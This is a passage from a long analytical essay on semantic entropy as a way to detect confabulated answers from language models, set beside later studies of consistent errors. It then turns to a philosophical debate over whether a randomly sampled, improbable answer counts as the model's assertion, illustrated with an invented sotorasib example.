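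Entropy calculated without the clustering step, which Farquhar and colleagues call naive entropy, treats every wording as a separate answer. In the earlier invented example, the sotorasib model opened its sentence in one of two ways and ended it with one of three letters, so it could write six different sentences. The entropy over those sentences is 1.47, compared with 0.80 over the three meanings. If the model always finished with C, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the naive entropy would be 0.67 because the opening would still vary.

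The clustering can wrongly separate answers that don't conflict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate clusters and scored the question as a likely confabulation.

A score of zero from ten draws also doesn't rule out minority answers. An answer with a probability of 0.05 fails to appear in ten draws about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). Even the invented sotorasib model, which gives 30% of its probability to minority answers, would produce ten identical answers in about 3% of tests.

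### How well the score predicts errors

The main experiment tested six chat models on five sets of questions, giving 30 pairs. The models were three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one Mistral Instruct, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school-level maths word problems, with 400 test questions from each set. Some sets come with a passage that contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

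They measured success with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 pairs, against 0.691 for naive entropy. P(True), the probability that a model says its main answer is true when shown its own sampled answers, reached 0.698. A classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.687. Semantic entropy's advantage was stable, with scores between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might become more competitive in very capable models.

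They also tested the score on the GPT-4 biographies, where it is harder to apply because a regenerated sentence may describe the person's family when the original described their profession, without disagreeing about any fact. So for each extracted claim, they had a language model write six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times in as few words as possible. For each question, they computed the entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim, then averaged the six results. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", they set that question's entropy to the maximum.

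The researchers judged 45 of the 150 claims to be false. Semantic entropy separated the false claims from the true ones better than P(True) did, and better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only after both methods had discarded the most suspicious 20% of claims. So the spread of a model's answers can contain information about its errors that the model doesn't give when asked, which is one reason to try training models to put that spread into words.

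Even in this test, where the original claim is one of the four answers, the score can't show which answer differs from the others. If three of the four agree, the entropy is 0.56 whether the biography's claim is one of the three or the one that differs.

### Which answer counts as the model's

Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1, with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50. To compute an AUROC, they also needed an answer to mark as right or wrong. For this they drew one more answer at temperature 0.1, which they describe as an estimate of the model's "best generation", and marked only that one.

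Decoding is nearly greedy at temperature 0.1, where the invented sotorasib model would answer G12D only about four times in a million. The marked answer is therefore almost always the leading answer, at least for short replies in which the most probable tokens lead to the most probable meaning. In effect, Farquhar and colleagues treat the leading answer as the model's answer and use the other samples to judge how far to trust it.

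This is a reasonable choice, but it means the AUROC of 0.790 measures only how well entropy predicts that the leading answer is false. A user whose chatbot samples at temperature 1 may get a different answer, which has its own chance of being false. On the sotorasib question, the experiment would mark the invented model as correct, even though 30% of users would read something false.

The entropy also depends on the decoding settings. With a top-p of 0.9, the decoder keeps G12C and G12D, whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.90, and drops G12V. Ten draws could then never split into seven, two and one, and the entropy would be 0.53 instead of 0.80. Farquhar and colleagues didn't find their method particularly sensitive to such details, probably because the AUROC depends only on how the questions rank, and a setting that lowers the entropy of nearly every question can leave the ranking mostly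 intact. But the same entropy can mean different things under different settings, so a warning threshold chosen for one set of decoding settings may be wrong for another.

### Four kinds of answer with the same score

Semantic entropy is a property of a question as put to a particular model. The user who reads G12C and the user who reads G12D have asked the same question, so both answers get a score of 0.80. The score also doesn't show which answer the model finds more probable. The model trained on bad sources has the probabilities of G12C and G12D swapped relative to the usual invented model, yet it gets the same score.

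| Answer | Model's probabilities for G12C, G12D, G12V | Probability of this answer | Semantic entropy | If the user asks again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G12C: leading and true | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Usually gets the same true answer |
| G12D: minority and false | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Usually gets the true answer |
| G12D: leading and false | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Usually gets the same false answer |
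| G12C: minority and true | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Usually gets the false answer |

Seven in ten users of the first model would get a warning about a true answer. Asking again helps a user who got a false minority answer, but it would probably lead a user who got a true one to reject it. Any system that abstains or takes a vote based on samples has the same problem.

Both false answers in the table are confabulations in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, so a confabulation can also be a leading answer.

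One way to separate a leading answer from a minority answer is to score the answer itself by how far it differs from the other samples. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested a score of this kind called CoCoA:

$$U(y^*) = u(y^*)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - s(y^*, y_i)\right]$$

Here $y^*$ is the answer being scored, $u$ is the uncertainty in its token probabilities, and $s$ is its similarity to each of the $N$ samples. If similarity were 1 for the same meaning and 0 for a different one, a split of seven, two and one would give an average difference of 0.3 for G12C and 0.8 for G12D. The two users would then no longer get the same warning. For the model with bad sources, however, the scores would be reversed and the true answer would look suspicious. Comparing samples can show whether an answer is typical of the model, but that is evidence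 of truth only if the model is generally reliable.

Samples can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Pawar and colleagues used AmbigQA, a set of questions with more than one reasonable reading. One asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives each of these answers across its samples has high semantic entropy but has said nothing false, though one reply explaining the variation would be more useful. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish between uncertainty that comes from the data and uncertainty due to a lack of information.

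### How many false answers are minority draws?

Pawar and colleagues found that repeated samples disagree much less than they would if random sampling caused most false answers, so resampling misses many errors. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 (20 in some tests on images of cheques) and looked at the questions on which a model had hallucinated. The share of these questions on which all the samples fell into a single cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial texts to summarise. Semantic entropy is zero for the single-cluster questions, just as it is for questions the model always gets right.

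Standard semantic entropy accordingly performed poorly on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, with AUROCs from 0.481 to 0.624 across seven datasets, which is close to guessing. The table below compares it with two other scores. Graded entropy is based on how similar the answers are to each other and doesn't sort them into clusters. For GPT-5.4, the token-based score was effectively the variation in the model's average token confidence between samples.

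| Task | Standard semantic entropy | Graded entropy | Token-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Questions on a given passage (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
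| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

The two studies differ in several ways, so these figures don't show that semantic entropy's score fell from 0.79 to 0.5 as models improved. Pawar and colleagues gave the models the SQuAD passages, while Farquhar and colleagues withheld them. The long-document set has only 30 questions, and on every dataset the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

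The most important difference is probably the clustering. Instead of testing for entailment, Pawar and colleagues merged two answers if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) were similar enough. The cut-off was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the dataset. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" differ by one letter, so they would very likely end up in one cluster, whereas an entailment test should separate them. In one of the finance questions, a hallucinated answer differs from the correct date, 15 December 2022, only in the year. In the table, graded entropy did far better than the standard score on the summaries and the cheques, so GPT-5.4's samples must have differed in ways that the clustering missed. The 39% to 99% range therefore probably overstates how often the samples agreed, especially on tasks where an answer can be wrong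 in only a digit or a name.

Token probabilities can also reveal uncertainty that ten samples don't. Among the single-cluster questions, the token-based score was typically higher for hallucinated answers than for other answers on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers scored below the typical answer without a hallucination. In those cases, the model repeated a false answer, and its token probabilities didn't reveal the error either.

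*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) provides a second estimate that doesn't depend on clustering. The researchers gave three open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) more than 20,000 questions from each of two trivia sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they took one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5, then counted how many of the six matched the reference answer.

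| Result over six answers | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| All six correct | 65–67% | 31–35% |
| Some correct, some wrong | 3.4–3.8% | 4.7–5.3% |
| None correct | 29–32% | 60–64% |

Of the questions a model answered wrong at least once, it also gave a right answer on only 7% to 12%. On those questions, chance can decide whether the user reads something true. They are the only ones in this data where a false minority answer could have displaced a true leading answer, and on some of them the right answer will have been the rare one.

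A temperature of 0.5 makes unlucky draws rarer. The invented sotorasib model, with a 30% error rate at temperature 1, would get all six answers right in about 62% of such tests. Still, Simhi and colleagues classified 1,000 TriviaQA questions while varying the temperature up to 1.5, the number and length of the answers, and the prompt. Any two settings gave the same classification for 92% to 94% of the questions on average. Most of the variation came from removing the example questions from the prompt, so temperature seems to matter little here, and the mixed group is probably small at temperature 1 too.

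A model that gives no correct answers in six samples may have given six different wrong answers, as with STARD10, rather than repeating one. Most of those would be minority answers or come from a set with no clear leader. The trivia data only shows that the model rarely had a true answer to draw instead. These are also all short answers, so they can't show how many of the false claims in a long reply come from unlucky draws.

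### Errors that survive resampling

A model may repeat a false answer because its training data repeats it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this case in *The Confidence Manifold* using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions. They found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on four models (two versions of GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B). They explain that such a model confidently gives the wrong answer, so any signal from its outputs reflects its false belief.

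Probes on the same four models' internal activations scored between 0.80 and 0.94, which suggests that the activations contain information about truth that the sampled answers don't. But the models were reading right and wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, so the result may not hold for answers the models generate. The probes also learned from labelled examples, and probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on other question sets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 across eight models. Training on several datasets helped considerably in the larger models.

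The advantage of probes may also be specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, Cho and colleagues found that P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on Qwen2 7B, about as well as a simple classifier that used the model's activations. Their comparison used P(True), not semantic entropy, but it fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that a model's outputs are informative about many ordinary errors.

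The wording of a prompt, as well as bad training data, can cause repeated errors. Simhi and colleagues took the questions that each model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with a different introduction, such as a request for help or an instruction to be accurate. The models got between about 4% and 14% of them wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal with one prompt, but named the Arctic fox when an instruction to be truthful was added.

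Some of these errors came with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors fell on the certain side, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, the share by semantic entropy was 23% on TriviaQA and 31% on Natural Questions. Sampling at temperature 0.5 instead of 1 gave similar results.

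The certain errors were also more stable than the rest. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the overlap between the certain errors from two different prompts was 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for equally large random selections of errors. This makes it unlikely that the certain errors are just noise at the edge of the cut-off.

For such a question, the most probable answer is right under one prompt and wrong under another. Semantic entropy can't reveal this, because it keeps the prompt fixed and varies only the random seed. Kim and Kang's experiments raised the same problem for confidence scores. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method to rephrased questions, which they compare to a cross-examination. That would have exposed the problem in the Arctic fox example, but not a misconception that the model repeats under every wording.

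### Two opposite uses of "confabulation"

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a classification that makes rewording the central test. It uses "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues meant in the paper that introduced their definition, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

Kim and colleagues take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again with paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings, none of which add information. Their experiments used 30 paraphrases and five decoding settings, from greedy decoding to temperature 0.7. If any condition produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People tend to answer "two" although they know that the ark was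 Noah's. If no condition produces the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation, after the medical term for the false memories with which some patients with brain damage fill gaps in their knowledge.

| Behaviour when someone keeps asking | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes G12D, sometimes the correct G12C | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
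| A different wrong function for STARD10 each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same misconception under every wording and setting | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always wrong with one wording, right with another | Low semantic entropy, so the method misses it | Semantic illusion |

An error is a confabulation in both senses only if it is arbitrary and the model never gives the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues introduced their term with the example of a model that alternates between two KRAS mutations, which isn't a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' definition. Readers told that a method "detects confabulations" therefore need to know which definition applies, because the method could work very well for one and hardly at all for the other.

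Kim and colleagues' labels also depend on how many paraphrases of a question are tried. Adding paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, since a right answer that has already appeared can't disappear. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from all 30. For the median semantic illusion, the right answer appeared under only 17% of the paraphrases in a Gemma model and 13% in a Llama model. So in many of these cases, the right answer was a minority answer when counted across wordings rather than random seeds.

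They put errors with expressed uncertainty in a separate category, which they don't count as hallucination. A question belongs there if the model never answers it correctly but expresses doubt under at least one of the conditions. Oddly, this would include a question where the model states a wrong answer flatly to a user but says "I don't know" when an instruction invites it to. The classification is useful for finding out what the model can recognise about its own ignorance, but it doesn't help the user who got the flat statement.

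Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods with these categories and found that detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. This may partly apply to the biography experiment, where Farquhar and colleagues assigned the maximum entropy to questions that GPT-4 mostly declined to answer. Kim and colleagues also found that signals based on meaning worked best for semantic illusions, while signals from inside the model worked best for errors that no rewording corrected.

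### How much a low score reassures

Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that it was never meant to detect consistent errors. Farquhar and colleagues exclude misconceptions from training data, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They say that these have different causes and need different treatment, and that the method doesn't guarantee factual answers. On this view, the TruthfulQA result is no objection, because the benchmark's questions are meant to provoke the kind of error that the method leaves out. The 0.790 may also understate how well the method detects confabulations, because Farquhar and colleagues scored it on every wrong answer, including consistent ones that it couldn't have caught.

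This is a good reply about what the method is for, but Farquhar and colleagues also claimed that confabulations are a principal category of the errors that models actually make. Their evidence was that the classifier trained on activations did worse than semantic entropy, even though it could in principle detect other kinds of error. This is fairly weak evidence even for the models they tested, because the classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset and Cho and colleagues got much better results from activations, though on a different task. It is weaker still for newer models, because their single-cluster figures suggest that many of their errors are not arbitrary, even after allowing for the coarse clustering.

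The exclusion also doesn't help someone who has an answer and a score but can't tell which kind of error, if any, is behind the answer. Suppose that 30% of a model's leading answers are false, and that its samples agree on 60% of the questions where the leading answer is false and 90% of those where it is true (invented figures). Of every 100 questions, the samples agree on 18 with a false leading answer and 63 with a true one, so agreement lowers the chance that the leading answer is false only from 30% to about 22%. They disagree on 12 questions with a false leading answer and 7 with a true one, so disagreement raises that chance to about 63%. With figures like these, disagreement changes the chance of error much more than agreement does. Agreement lowers it even less when more of the model's false answers are consistent.

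## Is an improbable sampled answer the model's assertion?

A model that gives G12D a probability of 0.20 and then writes "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" has asserted something on some theories of assertion but not on others. Theories that define assertion by its causes tend to exclude the reply, because no belief in G12D produced it. Theories based on norms or commitments can include it, since people can break a rule or take on a commitment however they came to say the words. Some philosophers think that models assert nothing, but their reasons mostly apply equally to G12C, the model's most probable answer. If models can make assertions, a low probability probably doesn't by itself disqualify an answer.

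### Four theories of assertion

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, distinguish representing something as true from taking a stand on it. Someone who imagines a red ball represents the ball as red without claiming that it is. The philosopher Scott Soames therefore thinks taking a stand is a further step. Peter Hanks thinks describing a thing as red is already a commitment, so on his view any system that represents G12D as the drug's target has taken a stand.

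If Soames is right, a theory of assertion has to supply the further step. Cappelen and Dever sort the existing theories into four families, which define assertions as sayings with certain norms, effects, causes or commitments. They leave it to others to apply these theories to AI, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a real category.

Norm theories disagree about whether one must assert a claim only if it is true, only if one has warrant for it, or only if one knows it, and on some weaker versions it is enough to believe that one knows it. The G12D reply breaks the truth rule, and a model that gives the answer a probability of 0.20 has little warrant for it. But a statement that breaks the rule can still be an assertion, just as a footballer who commits a foul is still playing football. Otherwise nobody could assert a falsehood under the truth rule. The flat G12C reply probably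 breaks the knowledge rule too, because someone who is 70% sure of a claim usually doesn't count as knowing it. So the rules make G12D a worse assertion than G12C, but they give no reason to call only one of them an assertion.

Theories that define assertion by its effect also treat the two replies alike. If asserting something means saying it in a way that leads people to believe it, a user will probably believe an unhedged G12D as readily as an unhedged G12C. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, mention a more careful version in which an assertion has the function of producing true beliefs. They cite Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's argument that fine-tuning can give a model the function of writing true or informative sentences. A false reply could then have the same function as a true one but fail to perform it, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping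 blood.

Causal theories give the least support for treating the minority answer as an assertion. On the simplest one, an assertion expresses a belief that helped to produce it. If 0.20 is anything like the model's credence, the model did not believe the answer was G12D, and the letter D came from a random draw on probabilities that favoured C. This version is too strict, because liars make assertions without believing them. Williams and Bayne think it more plausible that a speaker needs the capacity to believe or disbelieve what they say. A model with credences would have that capacity whichever letter was sampled.

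The philosopher Bernard Williams tied assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". A liar decides to say something false, but neither the softmax nor the random draw looks like a decision to say D instead of C.

Reasoning can change whether an answer counts as an assertion, even on a causal theory. In some runs of the hypothetical reasoning model, the instance has already settled on G12D before the reply begins. By then, something in the instance favours G12D and helps produce that answer. Chance had its effect earlier, as when someone happens to pick up a bad textbook and later sincerely repeats a claim from it.

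Commitment theories concern what follows the utterance. In John MacFarlane's version, someone who asserts a claim commits to withdrawing it in any later context where it turns out to be untrue. How the speaker came to say it doesn't matter. Williams and Bayne add that we expect people to defend their assertions against reasonable challenges, explain their reasons and not contradict themselves a moment later. They think advanced chatbots meet these expectations to an impressive degree. If so, a chatbot that has just said G12D should behave much like one that has just said G12C.

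One can object that a tendency to withdraw a claim isn't a commitment to withdraw it. A model that gave up true claims as easily as false ones whenever a user complained would not be committed to either. Commitment theories therefore count G12D as an assertion only if models can commit themselves to anything, and the answer's low probability doesn't affect whether they can.

### Moore's paradox

A rule of assertion applies only to speakers for whom it is in force. Williams and Bayne quote Peter Pagin's comparison to chess, which people can't play unless its rules apply to their moves. If models treated asserting something as implying that one believes it, that would be some evidence that such a rule applies to them.

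Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this with sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves can be true at once, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert the whole sentence. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained this puzzle, now called Moore's paradox, by saying that people who assert something imply that they believe it.

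The researchers gave 12 models 200 such sentences, all spoken by a character called Robin, along with an ordinary version and a contradictory version of each. Overall, the models were most likely to accept the ordinary sentences as making sense, less likely to accept the Moorean ones, and least likely to accept the contradictions. People rank them in the same order. The models also distinguished asserting a sentence from merely saying the words. When Robin read the claim aloud from a worksheet and then said that she didn't believe it, the models' acceptance of Moorean sentences rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. The same change raised acceptance of the ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points.

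The models then rated how likely Robin was to say each of four things in 12 situations. In one situation, her evidence shows that a claim is true but she believes it is false, like someone who has read the engineering report on a glass skywalk and still expects it to collapse. Nearly all the models rated a flat denial of the claim as something she could say, which would follow her belief rather than her evidence. Most of the models' answers fitted the rule "Assert only what you believe" better than the rule "Assert only that for which you have proper justification".

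Under the belief rule, it is improper for a model that favours G12C to answer G12D without a hedge. However, the study asked about Robin, not about the models' own replies. The models also seemed to be applying a remembered rule. When asked which situations might have led Robin to say a Moorean sentence, they often chose ones in which, by their own ratings, she wouldn't have said it, and they did this more often with reasoning. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. A model could know the belief rule without its own replies being subject to it, so this is weak evidence that the rule governs what models themselves say.

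### Slips, guesses and lots

People also sometimes say things that don't match their most confident view. A pharmacist who means to say that sotorasib targets G12C, but says G12D by a slip of the tongue, has arguably not asserted that it targets G12D. She will correct herself if she notices.

A minority answer may not be a slip like the pharmacist's, because it isn't clear that the model meant to give the leading answer, or any other, before the draw. The developer set the decoder to sample, so the invented model outputs G12D two times in ten when everything works as designed. The pharmacist also carries on after her slip as if she had said G12C, whereas the model computes its next token from a text that contains G12D.

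A guess is also a poor match for an improbable sampled answer. A pharmacist who thinks G12C is the most likely answer will name it if she has to guess. She might mention G12D as a second possibility, but if she stated it flatly, we would suspect that she was lying or joking.

Drawing lots is a closer analogy to sampling. Suppose the pharmacist puts ten slips of paper in a jar, seven marked G12C, two marked G12D and one marked G12V. She draws one for each customer and announces the result as a fact. A customer who hears G12D can reasonably complain that she had no business telling them that, and the complaint makes sense only if she did tell them. So an answer chosen at random can still be an assertion. But the pharmacist chose to use the jar and spoke in her own name, whereas a chatbot's developer chose to sample and no person announces the answer. The example therefore doesn't show that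 a model can make assertions.

People's estimates may also be samples. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. If the first guess had used everything the person knew, a second one should not have helped. Vul and Pashler concluded that people draw their guesses from a distribution of possible answers in the mind.

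Nobody concludes from this that a person's first guess wasn't their own, which weakens the argument that an answer can't belong to a speaker if it was drawn at random from what they find plausible. The comparison is limited, though, because the participants were estimating quantities that few people know, whereas a pharmacist who is 70% sure of a drug's target doesn't give different answers to different customers.

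### The argument that models assert nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's replies assert nothing because their words have no meaning. They hold that what words mean on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and that models can't have the right kind of intentions.

In their main example, a woman called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat, but most people would still judge that what she said is false. Her intention therefore seems to determine what she said, even when a different interpretation is more reasonable. The intention needn't be conscious, as long as her thought about an animal explains why she spoke.

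Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models lack even this kind of intention. Training teaches a model which numbered tokens tend to follow which others, but nothing in the numbers indicates that they stand for words, let alone that the words stand for things. If people used the same sentences with very different meanings, a model trained on their texts would plausibly end up with the same weights.

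Random sampling is part of their case. Sita can choose between many wordings that all express the same belief, whereas a decoder chooses between tokens that don't share a meaning, some of which have no meaning at all. Sampling can also produce inconsistent answers to the same question in the same context, as it does with the invented sotorasib model.

This part of the argument is weak because it gives no reason to deny meaning to replies from greedy decoding, which always produces the same output for the same prompt. It is also weak where the samples agree, as they did on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions in Simhi and colleagues' tests. On those questions, the different wordings express the same answer, as Sita's do.

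Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (list of numbers) whichever meaning is relevant, but this is true only of the first step. Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that each later layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays", for example, it combines the two names into a single representation and retrieves the stored association with basketball. So a model's internal states can distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, though this doesn't prove that the model intends anything.

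Other philosophers deny that meaning requires such specific intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel actually proved it. Though Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, she has said something false about him, because she learned the name from people who use it for him. Similarly, a model learned "G12D" from people who use it for a particular mutation, so its reply might be about that mutation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as her source did. They take this point from Saul Kripke, who says that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor.

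Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the user supplies the meaning of the model's reply. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence, a passer-by would read it as one without thinking that the ant had claimed anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning that readers supply "ersatz meaning", and accept that people can learn a lot from it. On their view, the G12D reply is strictly neither true nor false, although a user who interprets it in the natural way ends up with a false belief. G12C, the model's leading answer, is also neither true nor false on this view, so someone who accepts their argument should deny that the model asserts either answer.

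### Almost assertions

Even if models have no beliefs or intentions, they might still do something much like asserting. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, calls this "quasi-assertion". Learning from what others say may require only that some information state reliably causes the sentence, whether or not that state is a belief. An airport announcement seems to inform passengers in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it.

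Probability matters more for quasi-assertion than for the other proposals. The information in the sotorasib model favours G12C, so it doesn't reliably cause the model to say G12D. A defender could reply that the reliability of the whole process is what matters, and that it gives the true answer seven times in ten. But it is hard to say how reliable the process has to be. Even if seven in ten is enough for this question, the defender still has to explain the STARD10 case, where the model has no reliable answer.

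Almotahari himself rejects quasi-assertion. He argues that, in the standard case, people pass on knowledge by cooperating, and that a cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to take the other person's goal in the conversation properly into account and act accordingly. In a joint activity, this kind of respect calls for respect in return, so if models had it for us, we would owe it to them. But we don't owe a chatbot an explanation for closing the browser tab during its reply, as we would owe a person for walking away while they were mid-sentence. Almotahari concludes that models don't have discursive respect or anything that could do the same job, and so can't assert.

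The argument depends heavily on the intuition about the browser tab. Almotahari suggests that we owe a chatbot nothing because disrespect can't harm it. But a system could be reliably disposed to give people what they need even if no one could harm it. He also uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for speech that transmits knowledge in this cooperative way. He accepts that the everyday sense covers any broadly declarative speech, so he could agree that the G12D reply is an assertion in that sense.

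Williams and Bayne think assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day seems to do something like assert that she went to the zoo, though she may not fully understand the word or the rules of assertion. They call this "proto-assertion" and argue that chatbots do it too. Their evidence includes an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks whether statements are true. Shifting the activations along it made the model treat false statements as true, so this internal state affects the model's behaviour somewhat as a belief does.

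Butlin and Viebahn are more sceptical. They argue that speakers can assert only if others can sanction them for breaking the rules. For this, others must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to how others rate it, and losing it must be bad for the speaker. They accept that some chatbots may meet the first two conditions but doubt that any current chatbot has interests that losing credibility could damage. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints, which nobody would say asserts the temperature. On Williams and Bayne's view, one would expect a proto-asserter to meet two of the three conditions. They could add that the thermometer has few of the other features of an asserter, since it can't explain, defend or retract a reading.

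If assertion comes in degrees, a minority answer can be less of an assertion than a leading one. Both replies come from a model with the same training and function, and the model can defend either. But if its belief-like states favour G12C, the G12D reply lacks the link to those states that helps make the G12C reply resemble a person's assertion. This seems more accurate than saying that the random draw makes no difference or that it removes the assertion altogether.

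### Who is the speaker?

"The model asserted G12D" also assumes that the model is the speaker. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model, strictly speaking, only computes probabilities and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot app. For the sotorasib question, the model returns only the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so it has asserted neither G12D nor G12C.

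The speaker could instead be the model and the decoder together. This combination produces sentences, and Shanahan thinks that belief makes sense only for things that behave in some way. Herbold and Lemmerich's remark that a new temperature amounts to a new model seems to support this view. The sotorasib system would then be one speaker at temperature 1 and another at temperature 0.5, where it is less likely to answer G12D.

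Herbold and Lemmerich were writing about how to measure uncertainty, not about who is speaking. If their view also applied to speakers, it would have odd consequences. A developer who lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.9 in the middle of a chat would replace one speaker with another, and the combined system would regularly contradict itself by telling some users G12C and others G12D.

Another candidate is the single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. One can attribute these from behaviour while leaving open whether they are real beliefs and desires. He thinks a quasi-agent is a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory, not a model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin explain that hardware is a poor candidate because different servers can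 handle successive messages in one conversation, and one chip can process several conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar view, on which the individual is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines run it. They differ from Chalmers on conversations in which a company switches models partway through. Chalmers thinks one individual persists, but Beckmann and Butlin count one for each model. On both views, the users who read G12C and G12D talked to two speakers who disagreed with each other, and neither speaker contradicted itself.

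The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that a conversation contains no lasting individual, because only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the network stores internal vectors for every token it has processed and uses them in each new prediction. By their count, the prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Once the decoder adds D to the text, the network also computes vectors for D, which can influence every later word, so the random draw becomes part of the state of whatever is speaking.

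Timing is still a problem, because the conversation gave D a probability of only 0.20 just before it produced D. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) give a similar example in *Role Play with Large Language Models*. A user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, which is supposed to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The chatbot had not settled on an object until the decoder sampled its name. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes such a model as a simulator that produces "a set of simulacra in superposition", meaning many possible characters at once.

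On this view, the draw helps determine which speaker there is, so it doesn't misrepresent a view the speaker already held. The example fits less well for a model that reasons first, because the model could write down its object before the game begins, and the object would then be fixed. The sotorasib case also differs from the game because its question has a right answer, which the model's probabilities favoured, while any object that fits in the game is as correct as another.

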